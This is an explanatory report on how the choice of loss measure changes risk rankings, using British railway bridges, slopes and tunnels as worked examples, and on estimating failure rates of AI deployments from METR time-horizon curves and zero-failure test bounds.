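The choice of loss can decide which bridge ranks first. Suppose two bridges each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year, and a failure closes the line for 100 days. The country bridge carries 500 journeys a day and has no flood alarm, so a failure has a 1 in 5 chance of derailing a train. The city bridge carries 20,000 journeys a day and has an alarm that reduces this chance to 1 in 500. A derailment causes harm equal to three deaths. Preventing a death is worth £2 million and a journey is worth £5.

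| Expected loss per year | Country bridge | City bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | £1,200 | £12 |
| Lost journeys | £250 | £10,000 |
| Both together | £1,450 | £10,012 |

Counting only deaths and injuries puts the country bridge far ahead, while counting only journeys puts the city bridge far ahead. Adding the two puts the city bridge first, but that order depends on the prices put on journeys and on deaths and injuries. At 70p a journey, and with deaths and injuries counted double to reflect the legal preference for safety, the country bridge comes first, with a total of £2,435 against £1,424 for the city bridge. The probability of failure stays the same in all these calculations. Similarly, a hospital that counted only the staff time lost to AI errors could rank its deployments differently from one that counted only injured patients.

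### One scale for deaths, injuries and delay

A passenger can die in a derailment, break a wrist on the station stairs or miss a day's work because of a closed line. British railways put these harms on one scale by converting injuries into fractions of a death, then deaths into money.

RSSB's *GB mainline railway*, a glossary, gives the weights for the first step:

| Harm | Number equal to one fatality |
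|---|---|
| Death within a year of the accident | 1 |
| Specified injury to someone at work, such as a broken arm or an amputation | 8 |
| Injury that sends a passenger or member of the public straight to hospital | 40 |
| Other injury or shock that keeps a worker from normal duties for more than seven days | 100 |
| Any lesser injury or shock | 1,000 |

On this scale, a year with one death, four passengers taken to hospital and 200 minor injuries comes to 1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.3 FWI. The scale allows comparisons between very different dangers. RSSB puts the risk to track workers at 10.56 FWI a year, about 1,100 times the figure Lamb and colleagues report for passenger trains derailed by scour. The two numbers may come from different editions of the Safety Risk Model, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

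The weights are a choice, and changing them can change a ranking. According to RSSB's *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021), the rail industry adopted new injury categories and weights on 21 January 2021, mainly to match the current rules for reporting injuries. Under the old weights, a passenger who spent more than 24 hours in hospital counted as a tenth of a death, and one who went to hospital but left sooner counted as one two-hundredth. Now both count as one fortieth if they go to hospital directly from the accident.

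Suppose one accident puts two passengers in hospital for several days, and another sends ten to hospital, all of whom go home that evening. The first was worse on the old scale, at 0.2 FWI compared with 0.05 for the second. On the new scale the second is worse, at 0.25 FWI compared with 0.05 for the first. The scour figure of 0.00943 dates from 2018, so it uses the old weights.

Britain has a second official scale, which allows comparison with other European countries. The Office of Rail and Road's *Common Safety Indicators* (2026) covers only significant accidents, counts each serious injury as a tenth of a death, and leaves out minor injuries. A danger that causes many minor injuries, such as slippery platforms, therefore carries less weight on this scale than in FWI.

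The second step uses the *value of preventing a fatality* (VPF), a price for small reductions in risk spread over many people. It isn't meant as the worth of any particular person's life. If each of a million passengers would pay £1.90 to reduce their chance of death by one in a million, together they would pay £1.9 million to prevent one expected death. An analyst values a safety measure by multiplying the FWI it is expected to prevent by the VPF.

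RSSB updated the VPF in the 2025–26 financial year, according to its *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*, so the £1.9 million in the scour comparison is out of date. The comparison would still hold if the value were tripled, because the safety loss would rise only to about £54,000 a year. The railway has also used a higher value for accidents that kill several people. Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament, gives the value then used for preventing multiple deaths, or for risks close to intolerable, as £3.46 million. With a value like that, one accident that kills ten people counts for more than ten accidents that kill one each.

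An analyst needs a separate price for lost journeys and delays before adding them to the total. Lamb and colleagues priced journeys by their benefit to passengers. Railway companies also compensate one another for delays, but those payments mainly determine which company bears the cost. The value of a journey, with its range from 70p to £7, is much less certain than the weight of an injury, and it can affect the total more.

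Some analysts score each kind of damage separately instead of using a single scale. In *Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis of European Rail Traffic Management System*, Darowski, Peters and Lautenschlager (2026) did this for possible attacks on the signalling and radio system that European railways share. They scored safety, financial, legal and operational damage on levels up to "very high". For safety, harm below 0.1 FWI is low, from 0.1 up to 1 is moderate, and from 1 up to 3 is high. Harm of 3 FWI or more, or any death, is very high. With separate scores, analysts don't have to put a price on a death, but they have no rule for whether a very high operational loss matters more than a moderate safety loss. The top band also has no upper limit, so an attack that kills one passenger gets the same safety score as one that kills a hundred.

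## When ranking by probability and ranking by expected loss disagree

The country bridge and the city bridge were equally likely to fail, so only the loss could separate them. Usually the probabilities differ too. Suppose a common failure has probability p₁ and consequence c₁, and a rarer one has probability p₂ and consequence c₂. A ranking by probability puts the common failure first. A ranking by expected loss puts the rare failure first if p₂c₂ is greater than p₁c₁. Dividing both sides by p₂c₁ gives the condition for a rank reversal:

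c₂/c₁ > p₁/p₂

The rarer of two failures has the higher expected loss when the ratio of its consequence to the other's is greater than the ratio of the other's probability to its own. For example, a failure that is one-tenth as likely as another has the higher expected loss if it is more than ten times as bad.

### Two designs for a power system

Eisenberg and Alderson describe a power system with two possible blackouts. The small one (a 10% chance of losing 15 megawatt-hours) is ten times as likely as the large one (a 1% chance of losing 1,000), but the large one would lose about 67 times as much energy, so it ranks first by expected loss. They use the example to compare two designs, each of which prevents one of the blackouts.

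| Design | Chance of losing more than 10 MWh | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.11 | 11.5 MWh |
| Prevent the small blackout | 0.01 | 10.0 MWh |
| Prevent the large blackout | 0.10 | 1.5 MWh |

A planner who minimises the chance of a blackout would prevent the small one. That cuts the chance by 91% and the expected loss by only 13%. A planner who minimises expected loss would prevent the large one, which cuts the chance by 9% and the expected loss by 87%. (A real choice would also depend on what each design costs.)

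The two measures disagree only if the large blackout exceeds 150 megawatt-hours, and its size may be hard to estimate. If it were only 100 megawatt-hours, both measures would rank preventing the small blackout first. The disagreement also depends on which losses the planner counts as failures. If only losses above 15 megawatt-hours counted, the small blackout would be excluded, and both measures would rank preventing the large one first.

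Ranking by expected loss doesn't always put the worst case first. In another version of the example, Eisenberg and Alderson cut the probability of the large blackout to 0.1% and add a 5% chance of losing 20 megawatt-hours. The 15 megawatt-hour blackout contributes 1.5 megawatt-hours to the expected loss and each of the others contributes 1.0, so ranking by expected loss favours preventing the smallest and most frequent blackout. A planner who wanted to minimise the probability of losing 20 megawatt-hours or more would prevent the 20 megawatt-hour blackout instead.

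The probability of crossing a threshold also doesn't show how far past it a failure goes. Leblouba, Barakat and Awad (2025), in *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design*, adjusted two structures so that each failed about 1% of the time, then simulated each a million times. When a structure failed, the load exceeded its strength by an average of 1.01 units for one structure and 2.08 for the other, which faced rare extreme loads. A ranking by probability would tie them. To rank them by expected loss, an engineer would still have to work out the damage in money or lives that the excess causes.

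### How often the two rankings disagree

A simple model can give some idea of how common reversals are across a whole list of assets, which a single example can't show. The model's numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real railway. Let X be the natural logarithm of each asset's probability of failure and Y the natural logarithm of its consequence. Expected loss is probability times consequence, so its logarithm is Z = X + Y.

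Assume that X and Y are independent and normally distributed, that X has standard deviation σ, and that Y spreads k times as widely, with standard deviation kσ. Because X and Y are independent, the covariance of X and Z is just the variance of X:

Cov(X, Z) = σ²

Var(Z) = σ² + k²σ² = σ²(1 + k²)

Corr(X, Z) = σ² / (σ × σ√(1 + k²)) = 1/√(1 + k²)

If consequences spread three times as widely as probabilities, k is 3 and the correlation is 1/√10, or about 0.32.

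Now pick two assets at random. The difference between their X values and the difference between their Z values are both normal with mean zero, and they have the same correlation, ρ = 0.32. The probability ranking puts the pair in the right order when the two differences have the same sign. For normal variables with mean zero, the chance of this is a standard result:

P(right order) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π = 0.5 + 0.322/3.142 = 0.60

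Tossing a coin would get 50% of pairs right. The table shows the same calculation for other values of k and adds a ranking by consequence alone.

| Spread of consequences relative to probabilities (k) | Correlation of log probability with log expected loss | Pairs in the right order, ranking by probability | Pairs in the right order, ranking by consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.95 | 90% | 60% |
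| 1 | 0.71 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 60% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 53% | 97% |

An analyst who can measure only one of the two should therefore measure whichever varies more.

Many of the wrongly ordered pairs differ widely in expected loss. Suppose that one standard deviation is a factor of about 3 for probability and about 32 for consequence, so k is 3. Half of the wrongly ordered pairs then differ in expected loss by a factor of more than 18. The VA's 215 high-impact uses form 23,005 pairs. If those uses had the same spread, ranking them by error rate would put about 9,100 of the pairs in the wrong order.

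### When probability alone is good enough

Ranking by probability works well when all the failures would cause about the same loss. *A mechanical and economical based framework to help decision-makers for natural hazards* (Tisserand and Ragueneau, 2019) makes this point for the French rail network.

The paper illustrates its method with five invented bridges exposed to earthquakes and floods. The cost of a failure, including disruption, runs from €3.7 million for bridge 2 to €10.8 million for bridge 4. Bridge 4 accounts for 38% of the expected loss and bridge 2 for 27%. Dividing each share by the cost of a failure shows that bridge 2 is about 2.1 times as likely to fail as bridge 4. But a failure of bridge 4 costs 2.9 times as much, so bridge 4 ranks first by expected loss, while bridge 2 ranks first by probability. Ranking by probability therefore puts the wrong bridge first, even though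 costs vary much less than probabilities in this example. Bridges 3 and 5 are at the bottom of both rankings because their probabilities of failure are too low for a threefold difference in cost to move them up.

In a network, failures at different places can have identical consequences. Deriba and Yang (2024), in *Performance-Based Risk Assessment for Large-Scale Transportation Networks*, modelled Oregon's main roads, including 1,938 road links with vulnerable bridges. They assigned the failure probabilities at random, so the results test their method and don't describe the real bridges. For each link, they estimated the share of the network's expected capacity loss that occurs when that link has failed. Two consecutive links on the coast road carry the same through traffic, and the one more likely to fail also had the larger share of the loss.

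They found that the two rankings put a pair of links in opposite orders. One link is on Interstate 5 near the state's southern border, where drivers have few alternatives, and the other is in Portland, where they have many. The Interstate 5 link had a slightly lower probability of failure (0.469 against 0.480) but a larger share of the loss (0.524 against 0.430). This is a weak example of a reversal, because the probabilities are so close that a difference in consequence of about 2% is enough to change the order. The estimates are also noisy. If links fail independently, as the model assumes, a link's share of the loss can't be smaller than its probability of failure, because losing a link never adds capacity. The Portland link's share should therefore be at least 0.480, but the estimate is 0.430.

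Probability also works better when the most likely failures tend to be the worst ones. If log probability and log consequence have a correlation r, the correlation of log probability with log expected loss becomes:

(1 + kr) / √(1 + k² + 2kr)

When k = 3, ranking by probability orders 60% of pairs correctly if r = 0, 74% if r = 0.5, and 44% if r = −0.5. It does worse than tossing a coin whenever r is below −1/k.

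In a well-run organisation, the probability of a failure and its severity are quite likely to be negatively correlated, because managers put most of their precautions where failure would do the most harm. A main line gets more inspections than a branch line. A hospital probably checks a tool that suggests doses more carefully than one that tidies meeting agendas. If the checks work, the agenda tool will have a higher error rate but much lower expected harm. A safety team that ranked the two by error rate would take effort away from the dosing tool because earlier precautions had worked.

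### Tunnels, bridges and slopes

Railway engineers differ in how much their rankings account for consequences. *Seismic Vulnerability Assessment and Prioritization of Masonry Railway Tunnels* (2025) covers 83 tunnels and 20 rockfall shelters in north-west Iran. For each tunnel, the researchers used fragility curves to calculate the expected damage, on a scale from 0 to 3, from the strongest earthquake that each of 12 faults could produce. They summed the 12 results and added up to three points for cracks and other damage seen in inspections.

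They left out the consequences for traffic. Weighting the tunnels by importance would have required journey data and expert opinion, so they assumed that all the tunnels matter equally. The order does change when the inspection points are included, but because of the tunnels' condition, not the consequences of their failure. Tunnel 16 has the highest total for earthquake damage, but falls in the fifth subgroup of the top priority class once those points are added.

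It is fair to assume that tunnels on a single line are equally important, because closing any of them stops the same trains. But the line from Zanjan splits into branches to Jolfa and Razi, so tunnels before the split presumably carry the trains for both. The index also gives each fault's strongest earthquake the same weight whether it comes every 500 years or every 50,000, so it isn't quite a ranking by probability.

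Cabanzo, Torres and colleagues (2025) come closer to calculating a full expected loss in *Stochastic risk assessment of railway masonry arch bridges in seismic prone areas*. They combined fragility curves for three large bridges in Portugal with the local earthquake hazard and the cost of rebuilding. The Côa bridge in the north is the largest and most fragile of the three but gets the lowest priority, while the Mouratos bridge in the south is the smallest and gets the highest. They conclude that fragility alone may not be enough to set priorities.

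This reversal comes from differences in hazard, and consequences play almost no part in it. The design code's ground acceleration for Mouratos is nearly six times its figure for Côa. Over 50 years, the calculated chance of significant damage is 10% at Mouratos, 8% at Quinta Nova, the third bridge, and 6 × 10⁻⁵⁵ at Côa. The Côa figure is not literally credible, since the model is far more likely than that to be wrong, but no plausible difference in rebuilding cost could outweigh such a gap. Ranking the bridges by probability of damage would give the same order as ranking them by expected loss. The study therefore shows the danger of ranking by fragility without hazard, but provides little evidence about ranking by probability without consequence. It also leaves out the cost of closing the line, which Cabanzo and colleagues acknowledge could affect the order.

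Britain's railway ranks slopes by the consequences of failure as well as its likelihood. Examiners score the visible features of an embankment using Network Rail's *Examination of Earthworks Manual* (2017), and the weighted total puts it in one of five hazard categories, from A (least likely to fail) to E (most likely). Under Network Rail's *Management of Earthworks Manual* (2017), each slope also gets a criticality band from 1 to 5 for the safety consequences, based on a model of derailment risk. Network Rail combines the two in a matrix to find the sites with the highest safety risk. A slope in category D can rank above one in category E if a derailment at the category D slope would be much worse.

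The choice of sites matters because so few get any work. According to Network Rail's *Earthworks Technical Strategy* (2018), the company strengthens between 0.5% and 1% of its earthworks in each five-year funding period. With a little over 190,000 earthworks, that is roughly 950 to 1,900. The strategy also gives counts of failures, shown here as yearly averages:

| Period | All earthwork failures | Failures with potentially high consequences | Derailments |
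|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 to 2008–09 | 95 | 8.2 | 1.6 |
| 2009–10 to 2013–14 | 106 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 2014–15 to 2017–18 | 95 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The total number of failures hardly changed, but the number with potentially high consequences fell by almost half. Network Rail credits its 2012 earthworks policy, which set priorities by risk. The policy probably explains only part of the fall. Dangerous failures were already becoming rarer before the policy could have had much effect, and the bad-weather plans that the regulator required after the 2012 derailments also reduced the danger to trains.

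Network Rail had better evidence for the probability side of the matrix than for the consequence side. Arup's *Part A Reporter Mandate AO/049* (2015), a review for the regulator and Network Rail, found that the revised hazard categories matched past failures better than the old ones, but found "limited evidence" that the new consequence scale made a difference. (A separate team at Arup had helped develop some of the material behind the policy.) The reviewers also pointed out that regional managers had no guidance on choosing sites to prevent delays, such as sites on a line needed for diversions. The matrix counts derailments but not lost journeys, so it would rank the country bridge above the city bridge.

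Ten years later, the Office of Rail and Road's *Safety strategy chapter 6b civil engineering assets* (2025) still lists better understanding of the consequences of failure as one of the regulator's aims. Some of the missing estimates are now available. RSSB's *Case study risk from soil cutting failures* gives estimates for individual cuttings of both the probability of a failure and the probability that it blocks the line, which depends on the cutting's size and shape. With these estimates, a cutting that often sheds a little soil into a wide ditch can rank below one that rarely fails but would bury the track.

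### How scores bring the error back

Network Rail's grid is a *risk matrix*, a table with bands of probability along one side and bands of consequence along the other. A matrix includes consequence, but the bands can still put two risks in the wrong order. The risk analyst Tony Cox made this objection in 2008. Suppose every band covers a factor of ten, and two hypothetical slopes fall on either side of a boundary at a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000:

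| Slope | Probability per year | Loss if it fails | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 in 900 | £1.1 million | £1,200 |
| South | 1 in 1,100 | £9 million | £8,200 |

Both losses fall in the band from £1 million to £10 million, and the north slope is in the higher probability band. The matrix therefore ranks the north slope first, although the south slope has almost seven times the expected loss. Two slopes in the same cell can differ in expected loss by a factor of nearly 100, but the matrix ranks them equally. If Network Rail's earthworks were spread evenly over 25 cells, each cell would hold about 7,600, several times as many as Network Rail can strengthen in five years. The worst cells presumably hold far fewer, but engineers still need another way to choose within a cell.

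Multiplying scores causes a different problem. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a method common in mechanical engineering, analysts score each type of failure for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. Railways still use the method. *Risk Assessment and Response Prioritization for Railway Tunnels* (Kazemian, Hajimirzajan and colleagues, 2026) combines a version of it with two other ranking methods.

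The scores are *ordinal*, which means that they show the order of the levels but not the distance between them. Suppose that each step on a five-point scale stands for a factor of ten, that probability runs from 1 in 100,000 (score 1) to 1 in 10 (score 5), and that loss runs from £1,000 to £10 million. Leave detection aside. A failure with a probability score of 2 and a severity score of 3 gets 2 × 3 = 6. One with a probability score of 1 and a severity score of 5 gets 1 × 5 = 5. The actual expected losses are:

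1/10,000 × £100,000 = £10

1/100,000 × £10,000,000 = £100

Multiplying the scores ranks the failure with ten times the expected loss lower, because multiplication favours failures with middling scores over those that are very rare and very bad. On a logarithmic scale like this one, analysts should add the scores, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Adding gives 5 and 6, so the failure with the larger expected loss now ranks higher.

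Other schemes use a sensible scale for probability but give little weight to consequences. *Comparison of risk-based methods for bridge scour management* (Pregnolato, Giordano and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine methods for deciding which bridges most need protection from scour. Network Rail's method compares the predicted scour depth with the foundation depth and leaves out consequences, so the paper doesn't count it as risk-based. The other eight include some consequences, but only the methods from Taiwan and South Korea calculate any of them, and the rest use rough indicators. For example, England's road agency uses road type as a stand-in for traffic, and the Italian guidelines use bridge length as a stand-in for deaths.

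A rough indicator of consequence can be useful if its range is wide enough. Suppose a scheme multiplies each bridge's probability score by an importance factor between 1 and 1.5. The city bridge in the earlier example carries 40 times as many journeys as the country bridge, so in a ranking by expected lost journeys it should come first unless the country bridge is more than 40 times as likely to fail. Under this scheme, even if the city bridge has the highest factor, the country bridge comes first once its probability score is more than 1.5 times as high. Although the scheme includes consequence, its ranking is close to one by probability alone.

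Even an analyst who calculates expected loss can make the same error by leaving out rare events. Eisenberg and Alderson note that analysts often set a cut-off, such as a 1-in-100-year storm, to limit the number of scenarios. In their first example, leaving out everything with a probability of 1% or less would remove the large blackout and reduce the calculated expected loss from 11.5 to 1.5 megawatt-hours. The analyst would then choose to prevent the small blackout, like the planner who looked only at probability.

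### Whether a cheap score is good enough

People usually defend scores by saying that they take little effort and can be used without data. This defence has some merit. The Iranian researchers had too little information about the rock and masonry to draw a separate fragility curve for each tunnel. Network Rail's examiners can score a slope by walking over it. Pregnolato and colleagues accept that even a basic method may be good enough for preliminary screening.

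Missing data on failures is a poor reason to leave consequences out of a ranking, because consequences are often easier to estimate. A timetable shows how many trains use a bridge, even if nobody knows how deep its foundations are. Even very rough estimates of consequence can improve the ranking. In the earlier model with k = 3, one standard deviation is a factor of about 3 for probability and about 32 for consequence. If an analyst knows every probability exactly but estimates the consequences with random errors whose standard deviation is a factor of ten, ranking by probability times estimated consequence puts 82% of pairs in the right order, compared with 60% for ranking by probability alone.

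The defence is stronger when the true consequences are similar. If k is 1/3, one standard deviation of consequence is a factor of only about 1.5, and using the same rough guesses reduces the share of correctly ordered pairs from 90% to 65%. Most of the variation in the guesses is then error, so the ranking is better without them. The guesses improve the ranking only if their errors have a standard deviation below a factor of about 1.5. An analyst therefore needs at least a rough idea of how widely the losses vary before deciding to ignore the differences.

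Analysts can also use scores to estimate expected loss. When Network Rail revised its examination system in 2014–15, it replaced the labels "poor", "marginal" and "serviceable" with categories that each correspond to a probability of failure. An analyst could likewise assign a loss to each consequence band and multiply it by the probability, without extra inspections. If each band covers a factor of ten and the analyst uses its geometric middle, the probability and the loss are each wrong by at most a factor of about 3.2, and their product by at most a factor of ten. Any two assets whose estimates differ by more than a factor of 100 are then certain to be in the right order, provided they are in the right bands. These error limits don't apply to a top band with no upper limit, so analysts have to estimate the largest losses case by case.

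## Estimating how often an AI deployment fails

Network Rail can estimate a failure probability for each category of slope by dividing the number of recorded failures by the number of slopes in that category. Few organisations have either number for their AI deployments. Before looking for data, an analyst has to decide what counts as one failure and what counts as one opportunity to fail.

### Choosing the event and the exposure

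The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the probability depends on the event. The chance that a particular interaction causes harm is usually low. The chance that some interaction causes harm during the year is much higher, because it builds up over all the users and all the months. If a harm has a one-in-a-million chance per use, and people use the system a million times independently, then:

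P(at least one harm) = 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 = 0.63

A company could truthfully report this risk as 0.0001% or as 63%. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation puts their system in a lower risk class.

Calculating an expected loss requires the expected number of failures, which is 1 a year in this case. With 10 million uses a year the expected number is 10, and with 100 million it is 100, but the chance of at least one harm is over 99.99% in both cases. A ranking by the yearly chance of any harm would therefore treat the two deployments as practically equal, although one is expected to cause ten times as many harms.

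The expected number also doesn't depend on whether the failures are independent. Suppose they come in batches of 100, for instance because a faulty update affects many users at once. A million uses still produce one failure on average, but the chance of at least one failure drops from 63% to about 1%.

Analysts can't compare error rates that use different units of exposure, such as messages and notes, until they convert them into failures per year. For example, if a clinician sends a chat tool 20 messages to produce one note, and one message in 1,000 gets a harmful answer, about 2% of notes are affected.

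### What could serve as load

A single failure rate averages over easy and difficult uses, so it goes out of date when the mix of uses changes. A fragility curve would instead show the failure rate at each level of difficulty. No published study seems to have drawn one for an AI system under that name, but several have done something similar.

*ReSonAte* (2021), a method for estimating the risk of autonomous vehicles while they operate, includes a monitor that measures how far a neural network's input departs from its training data. An S-shaped curve converts the monitor's output into the probability that a safety barrier works. For vehicles, researchers can also use physical measures of load. For example, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tested stop-sign detection at different levels of cloud, rain, fog and sunlight. Weather is only part of the load,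 however, because a sign with altered colours, contrast and texture could cause a severe failure in perfect weather.

Written instructions have no equivalent of fog density, so researchers have to invent scales. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) has one for changes to the wording of a task and another for faults in the software tools that an AI agent calls. The light, medium and heavy levels of tool faults correspond to failures in 5–10%, 15–20% and 25–30% of calls. An organisation could measure its own failure rate from its logs. The wording scale adds up weights that the researchers assigned to changes such as synonyms, reordering and distracting text. A change that scores 0.2 isn't necessarily twice as difficult as one that scores 0.1, and there is no obvious way to measure these scores in ordinary use.

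*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) comes closest to a fragility curve for language models. It plots the accuracy of four older models at six levels of severity, starting with unchanged questions. From the lowest level to the highest, accuracy fell from 98% to 65% for o4-mini, the best of the four, and from 94% to 46% for gemini-2.5-flash. Accuracy declined gently through the first four levels of change and then collapsed at the fifth. The fifth level contains questions with impossible premises, which the models almost always failed to recognise, so the collapse reflects a new kind of question more than a more severe change of the same kind.

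Even imperfect scales can reveal differences that ordinary tests miss. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested ten leading models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, then altered each task in twelve ways. On average, the models lost 21.8% of their score on one benchmark and 26.4% on the other. Two models both scored 64.0 on the unaltered tasks of the first benchmark, but one lost almost three times as much as the other when the tasks changed.

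The results also depend on the tasks. In *AgentPerturb*, the most robust model on one benchmark ranked in the middle on the other. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that most models recovered well from tool errors, and that rewording the instructions made little difference on a benchmark where the environment tightly constrains the solution. Similar rewording caused pronounced drops for several models on a more open-ended benchmark.

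For hostile inputs, the load could be the number of attempts an attacker makes or the money the attacker spends. But attackers choose where to apply this load, so an analyst can't treat it as random, like rainfall.

### Task length as load

The best-developed measure of load is the time a task takes a person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, timed software engineers on tasks with automatic scoring, then had AI agents attempt the same tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe a version with 228 tasks. METR usually had about four people attempt each one and took the geometric mean of their successful times. For each AI model, it then fitted this formula:

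ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the human time and p is the probability that the AI succeeds. α reflects the model's general ability, and β controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. (This β is a slope, not the dispersion of the bridge curve.) Rearranging the formula gives the probability of failure:

F(t) = 1/(1 + (h/t)^b), where b = β/ln 2

The median load, h, is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the model is predicted to fail half the time. The curve is log-logistic and has nearly the same S-shape as the lognormal curve for bridges. Engineers also use the logistic form. For example, *Bayesian Hierarchical Methods for Modeling Electrical Grid Component Failures* (2020) uses it for fragility curves of power equipment.

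The *80% time horizon* is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed 80% of the time. It equals h divided by 4^(1/b), so the two horizons determine the whole curve. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), an online post, quotes METR's values for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. With h at 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon at 25 minutes, b is 0.81.

Horizons have since grown quickly. METR estimated a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster's blog post. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results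 in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra is about a working week and doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The table compares GPT-5 with a hypothetical model whose horizon is 40 hours. It uses the same slope for both, which is a reasonable simplification because Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope for all models predicted unseen results better than separate slopes did on nearly every measure.

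| Time the task takes a person | Chance that GPT-5 fails | Chance that the 40-hour model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 10 minutes | 11% | 1.1% |
| 1 hour | 34% | 5% |
| 8 hours | 74% | 21% |
| 40 hours | 91% | 50% |

An analyst would estimate a deployment's failure rate by combining the curve with the lengths of the tasks people give it, as engineers combine a bridge's curve with the frequency of floods. Those lengths may change with a new model. If staff gave GPT-5 ten-minute tasks and give its successor eight-hour tasks, the failure rate rises from 11% to 21%, even though the successor fails less often at every task length.

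### What the curve can't settle

Many deployments must fail far less often than one time in five. Extending GPT-5's curve gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, and a one-in-10,000 chance of failure only for tasks that take a person a tenth of a second. These figures are extrapolations and depend on the shape of the curve. A lognormal curve through the same 50% and 80% horizons gives a 0.7% chance of failing a one-minute task instead of 1.8%, and for a ten-second task the two curves differ by a factor of about nine. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result. The bridge records, by contrast, gave a good estimate of the low end of the curve but not of the median.

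A 50% chance of failure can be an average over tasks the model always completes and tasks it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the curve partly describes the share of tasks that are beyond the model, much as the scour curve describes the share of bridges too weak for a given flood.

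Retrying therefore helps less than it would if attempts failed independently. If each attempt failed independently half the time, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. With METR's split into thirds (tasks the model always completes, tasks it always fails, and mixed tasks), and assuming even odds on the mixed tasks, the figure is about 62.5%. In both cases, someone has to recognise the correct attempt. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated runs at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

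The same pattern helps a deployment that has to succeed every time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the task length at which four runs out of four succeed half the time was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Based on GPT-5's curve, it would have been nearly eight times shorter if runs failed independently.

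Zhao proves that METR's curve can't show whether the chance of failure per minute of human work is constant during a task. If it were constant, an engineer could calculate the failure rate of a long task from the rates of its parts. But tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, so when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for GPT-5, a chance of failure that rises, falls or stays constant during each task could produce exactly the same curve.

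Zhao ran four experiments on two openly available models. In each experiment, doubling the number of steps requested made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in the short and long versions. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for much of the effect. If the same happens in real work, multiplying success rates measured on short tasks will make long tasks look safer than they are.

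Human time is an uncertain measure of load. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were nearly equally difficult for AI, so moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is a much smaller advance than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time barely changed in any of these checks, which is reassuring for forecasters but doesn't help someone estimate the failure rate of one model.

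A test suite can have few tasks near a model's time horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could train for them, even by accident. By January 2026, METR had relatively few tasks left that the newest models couldn't do (METR, 2026).

The most serious objection for deployments is that the tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields, the time a task takes a human can be a poor guide to whether an AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video understanding and another study of a broad range of economically useful work. Both found only a weak link between human time and AI success. The November update added tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's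 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capability, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

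A hospital therefore can't use METR's curve to estimate how often its note-writing tool fails. It could copy the method by choosing a load that predicts errors in its own notes (perhaps the length of the appointment or the number of drugs the patient takes) and fitting a curve to a sample of notes that clinicians have checked.

### What tests without failures can show

Many deployments will pass all their tests. If a system fails independently with probability p per use, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which is about 3/n. This is the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n tests without a failure.

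| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | about 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Passing 10,000 tests without a failure is good evidence that a tool won't make frequent small errors, but it is almost no evidence about the one-in-a-million dose error that accounted for most of the expected loss in the clinical-notes example.

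The bound also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 10,000 tests are 100 questions asked 100 times each, and the answers to each question hardly vary, they provide little more evidence than 100 tests, and the upper bound is closer to 3% than to 0.03%.

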